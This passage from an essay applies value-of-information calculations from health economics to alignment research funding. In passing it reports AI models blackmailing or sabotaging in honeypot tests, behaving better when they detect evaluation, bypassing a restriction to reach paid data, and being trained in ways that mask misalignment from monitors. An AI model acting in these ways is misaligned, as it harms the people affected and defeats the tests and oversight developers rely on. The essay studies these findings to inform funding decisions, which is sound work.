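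- solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage (importance)
- an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress (tractability).

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average ratings for importance and tractability to get a "promise" score out of 25. Forecasting which new capabilities will emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.3. Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction or deceiving developers, also scored well. Monitoring AI agents came fourth. Some areas, such as controlling access to models and getting a model to reveal what it knows, were rated high on importance but low on tractability.

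The ranking is based on very few people's ratings. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", it would have dropped to third. The team left out 29 areas because they had too few ratings. Two of the 15 areas on its list of the most promising do not meet the team's stated cut-off of 4 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional.

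A deeper problem is that multiplying the ratings doesn't estimate what $10 million would achieve. People rate importance by how strongly they agree that a solution would significantly reduce harm, which shows how sure they are, not how large the reduction would be. An area that could prevent one disaster in ten and an area that could prevent half of them might both score 5. The importance rating is also for solving the whole problem, while the tractability rating is only for making measurable progress. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a similar exercise by a security company, lists importance and cost-effectiveness separately. Its most important items tend to need governments or large institutions, while its most cost-effective ones are shared tools and procedures.

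The survey by O'Brien and colleagues provides some inputs for an EVSI calculation, namely a list of research options, a budget and a rough idea of where experts expect progress. It lacks probability distributions, possible results and a decision that the results would inform. None of these AI studies estimates what a particular alignment project would be worth, though someone may have done so elsewhere in 2025 or 2026. Researchers could get closer by asking someone who rates agent monitoring highly what a $10 million project might find, how likely each finding is, and which developer or regulator would act differently because of it.

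## Applying the calculation to alignment research

The closest thing in AI development to a NICE decision is a company's choice of how to train its next model. The company already has a training method, its researchers propose another, and a test could compare the two before training starts. EVSI suits this kind of comparison fairly well. It is much less useful for pricing research that aims to invent new methods, as much alignment research does, because there is no choice for the results to inform.

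### The inputs, one by one

The table gives the nearest equivalent of each health input when a company is choosing a training method. The grades are rough judgments.

| Input | Equivalent for a choice of training method | How good it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Options to choose between | The current method, the new one, or both together | Good |
| Model linking evidence to outcomes | An argument from test scores to behaviour in use | Poor |
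| Prior | The record of earlier methods, plus researchers' judgment | Fair, if the company keeps records |
| Common value scale | None that developers share | Poor |
| Effective population | The tasks that the model will carry out | Good inside the company |
| Time horizon | The months until the company changes its methods or models | Fair |
| Uptake rate | Complete, because every copy of the model gets the same training | Good inside the company, poor elsewhere |
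| Probability model of the study's data | Repeated runs of a test, with standard statistics | Good |

Uptake is a weak point of most health analyses, but it is simple when the developer that pays for the research also acts on it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training data on older models at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic has applied the techniques that worked to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. A charity that paid for the same research couldn't make any developer use the results. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that details of Anthropic's set-up may matter in ways they haven't documented, so a method that works for one developer may not work for another.

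The techniques they tested added to each other, so a company can often use the old and new data together. An analyst who leaves out that option could badly misjudge the value of a test, just as leaving clopidogrel out of the heart-drug model changed its EVPI.

The lack of a value scale is a bigger problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic reports that these cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. This is a start on outcome data, but for a VOI calculation an analyst would also need to know how often each kind of action happens per million tasks and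 how many mild cases are as bad as one serious case.

Safety also has to be measured on the same scale as usefulness and cost. Researchers often use a cut-off instead of setting an exchange rate. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduce failures such as deception. They disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's score on a test of general ability. A loss of ability too small for the tests to detect carried no penalty, while a slightly larger one ruled the method out, however much safer it made the model. That rule is workable for a research project, but few companies would say it reflects how much they value safety.

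Results also go out of date quickly. Kutasov and colleagues note that techniques that work on today's models may be less effective on more capable ones. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A study of how well monitors catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning could therefore lose its value within a model generation or two. If a company expects to keep a training method for 12 months, a four-month study loses a third of its possible value for choosing that method, and a year-long study loses all of it.

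### Choosing between two training methods

Suppose researchers think there is a 60% chance that a new training method is better than the current one by 10 points of net benefit, and a 40% chance that it is worse by 8. A point can be any unit that combines safety, usefulness and cost. On average the new method gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 points, so a company that has to choose today should adopt it.

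If the company knew the truth, it would adopt the new method only when it was better, and would gain 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average. The EVPI is therefore 6 − 2.8 = 3.2 points.

Now suppose a test identifies the better method 80% of the time, whichever method that is. Its value comes from the cases where it favours the current method:

1. The test favours the current method in 44% of cases. In 32% it is right (0.4 × 0.8), and in 12% it is wrong (0.6 × 0.2).
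2. After that result, the chance that the new method is worse rises from 40% to 73%, which is 32 divided by 44. The new method now has an average loss of about 3.1 points, so the company keeps the current one.
3. If the test favours the new method, the company adopts it, as it would have done without the test.
4. The test therefore avoids an average loss of 3.1 points in 44% of cases, which gives an EVSI of 1.36 points.

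A test that is right only 60% of the time has no value. Even when the result favours the current method, the new one is equally likely to be better or worse. An even chance of gaining 10 or losing 8 has an expected gain of 1, so the company adopts the new method whatever the result.

| How often the test is right | Choice when it favours the current method | EVSI in points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | New method | 0 |
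| 70% | Current method | 0.44 |
| 80% | Current method | 1.36 |
| 90% | Current method | 2.28 |
| 100% | Current method | 3.20 |

Let *a* be the probability that the test is right. Following the test avoids a loss of 8 with probability 0.4*a*, but gives up a gain of 10 with probability 0.6(1 − *a*). It breaks even when 3.2*a* = 6(1 − *a*), which gives an accuracy of about 65%.

If a point is worth $100,000 to the company, it should pay up to $136,000 for a test that is right 80% of the time and nothing for one that is right 60% of the time. The result is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, but it gives the researchers specific assumptions to argue about. A sceptic who thinks the test is right 70% of the time would pay at most $44,000.

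Accuracy here means the chance of picking the method that is better in use, not the precision with which test performance is measured. Suppose the method with the better true performance on the test is also the better one in use 70% of the time. Running thousands more scenarios would then measure test performance almost perfectly, but the EVSI could not exceed 0.44 points. The company would need a different test to exceed that limit.

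### Do test scores carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues mainly tested models with "honeypots", invented scenarios in which a model can pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of them. They trained some copies of the model on scenarios much like the tests, using responses that explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. They trained other copies on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice.

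Training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios cut the rate of bad behaviour to around 1%, and training on only three million tokens of advice did as well. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The two models would be nearly tied if judged by the honeypots alone, but the advice-trained model did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on test-like scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour in audits that differed from the training.

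They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Suppose the new method in the worked example would pass the test whether it was better or worse. The result would still be correct 60% of the time, because the method is better 60% of the time. But it could never change the choice, so the EVSI would be zero.

A company that overrates a test like this can end up worse off than if it hadn't tested. Suppose the odds are reversed, so that the new method has only a 40% chance of being better. Adopting it would lose 0.8 points on average, so the company should keep the current method. If the company believes the test is 80% accurate, it will calculate an EVSI of 2.24 points and adopt the new method after a pass. But if the method was bound to pass, the company has paid for the test and also loses 0.8 points on average by adopting the method.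 The proof that EVSI can't be negative doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the decision maker knows how reliable the evidence is.

More generally, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". For instance, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a method works only in some contexts, a test in one context is a poor guide to how well it works in others.

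Results can also fail to carry over from a small experiment to a company's real training system. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

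Wen and colleagues then tried another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that the signal they got from the model was too weak, and that asking it for judgments differently might work. Even so, a company that had relied on the small experiment would have expected far too large an improvement.

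Chen and colleagues had more success. Their agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with harmful requests. For each, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) at once. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. It still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all of the audits in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

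The number of benchmarks seems to explain part of the difference from the honeypot results. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. But the main experiments used small models, and beating an untrained model is easier than picking the better of two serious methods. The winning score was also the best of roughly 150, so it was probably too high. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would typically score about 2.6 standard errors above the true value.

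Another difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Lindsey's team altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less aware that it was being evaluated. The model's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%. Patients also know they are in a trial, but trials can hide which treatment each patient is getting, and the main outcome is often death or something else that patients can't fake.

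There seems to be no published estimate of how often the training method that does better on a test also does better in use. Companies could start building one by comparing released models' test scores with later incidents. The four kinds of unintended action that Anthropic reported look little like blackmail or sabotage, so companies would also need tests of more ordinary misbehaviour.

Improving tests may therefore be a better use of money than running more of them. In the worked example, raising a test's accuracy from 70% to 80% adds 0.92 points, or $92,000, each time the company faces a similar choice. Wen and colleagues reach a similar view for a different reason. They expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, now that AI agents can propose methods and run experiments.

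### Research that creates new options

The EVSI formula compares the expected value of the best option on a fixed list before and after a study. The study can change which option looks best, but it can't add one to the list. Suppose no company can tell when a model is hiding its real reasons for an action. A project to invent a way to detect this wouldn't help anyone choose between existing methods, so its EVSI would be zero, even if the invention turned out to be extremely valuable.

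Health economists avoid this problem by using the method for research meant to guide near-term spending on health care, such as clinical trials, cost studies and disease surveillance. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (Woods, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) separates this work from basic science and preclinical research, which its method is not meant for. In the stroke case, VOI could put a ceiling on the value of a trial comparing clopidogrel with dipyridamole because both drugs already existed, but it couldn't have been used to estimate in advance the value of the chemistry behind either drug.

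An analyst can still estimate the value of an invention by multiplying the chance that the research produces a working method, the chance that developers use it, and the improvement over the best existing method. This is a legitimate expected value, but it isn't an EVSI. The analyst has to guess the first probability directly, like the probabilities in the payback approach, and can't calculate it from a prior and a study design.

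EVSI does apply to one part of an agenda, the funder's choice of whether to continue. Suppose an agenda would cost $10 million and has a 10% chance of producing something worth $80 million. The expected return is $8 million, so the funder should turn it down. But a small pilot might give promising results 80% of the time if the agenda would succeed, and 20% of the time if it wouldn't. Results would then be promising in 26% of all cases, and in 8% of all cases they would be promising and the agenda would go on to succeed. If the funder continued only after promising results, it would expect a return of $6.4 million (0.08 × $80 million) for a cost of $2.6 million (0.26 × $10 million), so the pilot is worth up to $3.8 million.

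This is a good argument for funding uncertain agendas in stages, but it depends heavily on the initial estimate of the chance of success. If that chance is 2% instead of 10%, the pilot is worth nothing, because even a promising result wouldn't justify funding the full agenda.

Some teams have moved towards work that should give results sooner. Nanda and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Projects like these are easier to value because someone is waiting for the answer. But a funder that relied on EVSI would favour them even if a longer agenda had better prospects, because the longer agenda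 would have no EVSI estimate.

AI agents may make this bias worse. Wen and colleagues hope that agents will take over well-specified problems so that people can spend their time on vaguer and riskier ideas. A funder paying for human researchers would then have fewer projects that EVSI can price.

### Why enormous stakes don't help with ranking

The high stakes may be a good reason to fund alignment research even if the chance of success is tiny, as its supporters often argue, but they don't help a funder choose between agendas. Suppose two agendas cost $10 million each, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If the first agenda has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe and the second has a one in a million chance, the first is worth $1 billion and the second $100 million, so both look worth far more than they cost.

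If the catastrophe would cost only $1 trillion, the first agenda is worth $10 million, which is exactly its cost, and the second is worth $1 million, a tenth of its cost. The decision about whether to fund them has changed, but the first is still worth ten times as much as the second. Writing *V* for the cost of the catastrophe and *p* for each chance of success, the ratio is

(*p*₁ × *V*) / (*p*₂ × *V*) = *p*₁ / *p*₂

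The stakes cancel out when the funder compares the two agendas, so the ranking depends only on the guessed probabilities. Anyone whose estimate of the second agenda's chance of success is 100 times the funder's will reverse the ranking, and no estimate of the damage can settle the disagreement.

Health funders rarely have this problem because the stakes differ from one study to the next, and analysts can measure much of the difference. A disease may affect 200 people a year or 20,000, and a wrong decision may put each patient in hospital for a day or shorten their life by several years. These differences can outweigh large errors in the prior. Alignment agendas also differ to some extent, so their stakes don't cancel completely. One agenda might prevent models from deceiving their developers, while another prevents criminals from misusing them. But the funder has to estimate how much of the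 total risk each agenda addresses, and has little more evidence for that than for the chances of success.

Researchers disagree widely about those chances. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, reproduces a graph by Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, showing three distributions of belief about how hard AI safety will be. Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones, so the success of today's methods doesn't settle how hard AI safety will be. Expert surveys like the one by O'Brien and colleagues show where researchers expect progress, but not how likely each agenda is to succeed.

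Even on narrow problems, researchers' expectations can be wrong. Wen and colleagues' agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas supplied by experienced safety researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. The agents were free to drop a researcher's idea, so this is only weak evidence about the ideas. Still, these results give little reason to trust guesses about agendas that will take years.

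### Is a rough estimate worth making?

The figures of $1 billion and $100 million above could easily mislead a funder, because they come from invented probabilities but would look much like Andronis and colleagues' figures for a cancer trial on a spreadsheet. Reporting a range across several priors, as Iskandar does, would be more honest. But for a long-term research agenda, that range could easily cover several powers of ten and so rule out very little.

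A calculation also leaves out any outcome nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with drug safety, where doctors know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often a drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems needed to count such harms. With advanced AI, analysts can't list everything that might go wrong, so they can't give each possibility a probability.

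This weakens the EVPI as well as the EVSI, because the EVPI is a ceiling on the value of research only if the analyst's model includes all the outcomes that matter. Before Claude 4, for example, Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough when people mostly used the AIs for chat, but it didn't prepare the AIs to use software tools on their own. An analyst who modeled only chat would have found little value in testing whether an AI with access to email would resort to blackmail.

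Carpenter and colleagues propose a partial remedy. One group would write detailed scenarios of possible disasters, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate their likelihood and cost. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a government exercise, they estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Repeating the process would let analysts include some disasters that nobody had previously imagined. The probabilities would still be judgments, and some possibilities would remain unimagined.

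Modelling can also cost more than the research it evaluates, so it makes more sense to run a cheap experiment than to calculate its value. Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour to run, and their whole experiment cost $18,000. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, that would buy three weeks of an analyst's time, whereas each of Andronis and colleagues' models took six months.

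These objections are much weaker when the study compares existing methods and the calculation takes an hour. Claxton and colleagues' argument for writing judgments down also applies here. Two researchers who don't write theirs down may argue about a proposal for weeks without noticing that they agree about the training method and disagree about the test.

An EVPI can quickly rule out a study. Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of a dataset and has no idea which is better, but the wrong choice would cost only $20,000. The EVPI is half of that, or $10,000, which pays for less than two weeks of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. The company could simply pick one. If the company has already decided to monitor all of its AI agents whatever a study finds, the study has no value for that decision.

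But a funder should use this screen only for studies whose main purpose is to inform a particular choice. The researchers who first found models blackmailing people in tests weren't choosing between two training methods, so a funder that required every study to inform a decision would have rejected their work. That work, together with Anthropic's own audits, revealed a problem, and the company then changed its training.

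### What a funder could ask for

Woods and colleagues' method is a good model for a simple version of the calculation, because it doesn't require a full probabilistic analysis. Analysts need to state how uncertain they are about the quantity the study will measure, how that quantity affects a programme's benefits and costs, and what else the money could achieve. From these they find the "trigger" value, at which the best choice changes.

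In Woods and colleagues' invented example, a health programme is expected to help 10% of patients, with a 95% range from 4% to 19%. Below about 7%, the money would do more good elsewhere. The programme looks worthwhile on present evidence, and learning the true figure would save the equivalent of 59 years of healthy life by avoiding a bad investment. At $300 for each healthy year, a funder should pay only up to about $17,800 for the study, even though the uncertainty seems large.

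Researchers also applied the method to HIV self-testing in Malawi. They estimated that a study of the programme's costs that reported within a year would be worth 67,000 years of healthy life, compared with 12,000 for research on its health outcomes. Alignment researchers might likewise find it more valuable to measure how much computing power a safeguard uses, or how much it reduces a model's usefulness, than to test whether it works. A company may already believe that the safeguard works but be unsure whether those drawbacks are acceptable.

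A funder could ask anyone proposing to compare alignment methods for a page of answers:

- Who will use the result, what will they choose between, and when do they have to decide?
- What would they choose today, and how likely is that to be wrong?
- What result would make them choose differently, and how likely is it?
- What evidence is there that this test predicts behaviour in use, and could a method pass it by training on similar material?
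- How long will the answer stay useful?

Rapid VOI already requires most of this in health, but it has no equivalent question about whether the test predicts behaviour. That question should probably matter most in alignment, because some results have carried over poorly.

A decision can depend on a simple threshold. For example, a company might plan to adopt a new training method unless it makes the model refuse more than 2% of harmless requests. If its researchers are nearly certain that the rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the company has little reason to pay for a more precise measurement. If they think it could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, a study could easily change the decision.

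Applicants have a reason to exaggerate the chance that their study will matter. An alignment funder could get its prior from a source other than the applicants, as the SWOG analysts did. For example, it could ask two or three outside researchers for their probabilities before showing them the applicant's. It could also ask the company named in the application whether the stated result would change its plans.

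Applicants who hope to invent a new method should get a different form that doesn't ask for an EVSI. The funder could ask why they think the approach might work, what they could show after a few months, what result would make them stop, and how much it would cost to get that far. For both kinds of project, the funder could record the forecasts before paying and compare them with what happened. A few dozen grants would be enough to show whether results that applicants called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time, and whether people acted on the results as they had promised.
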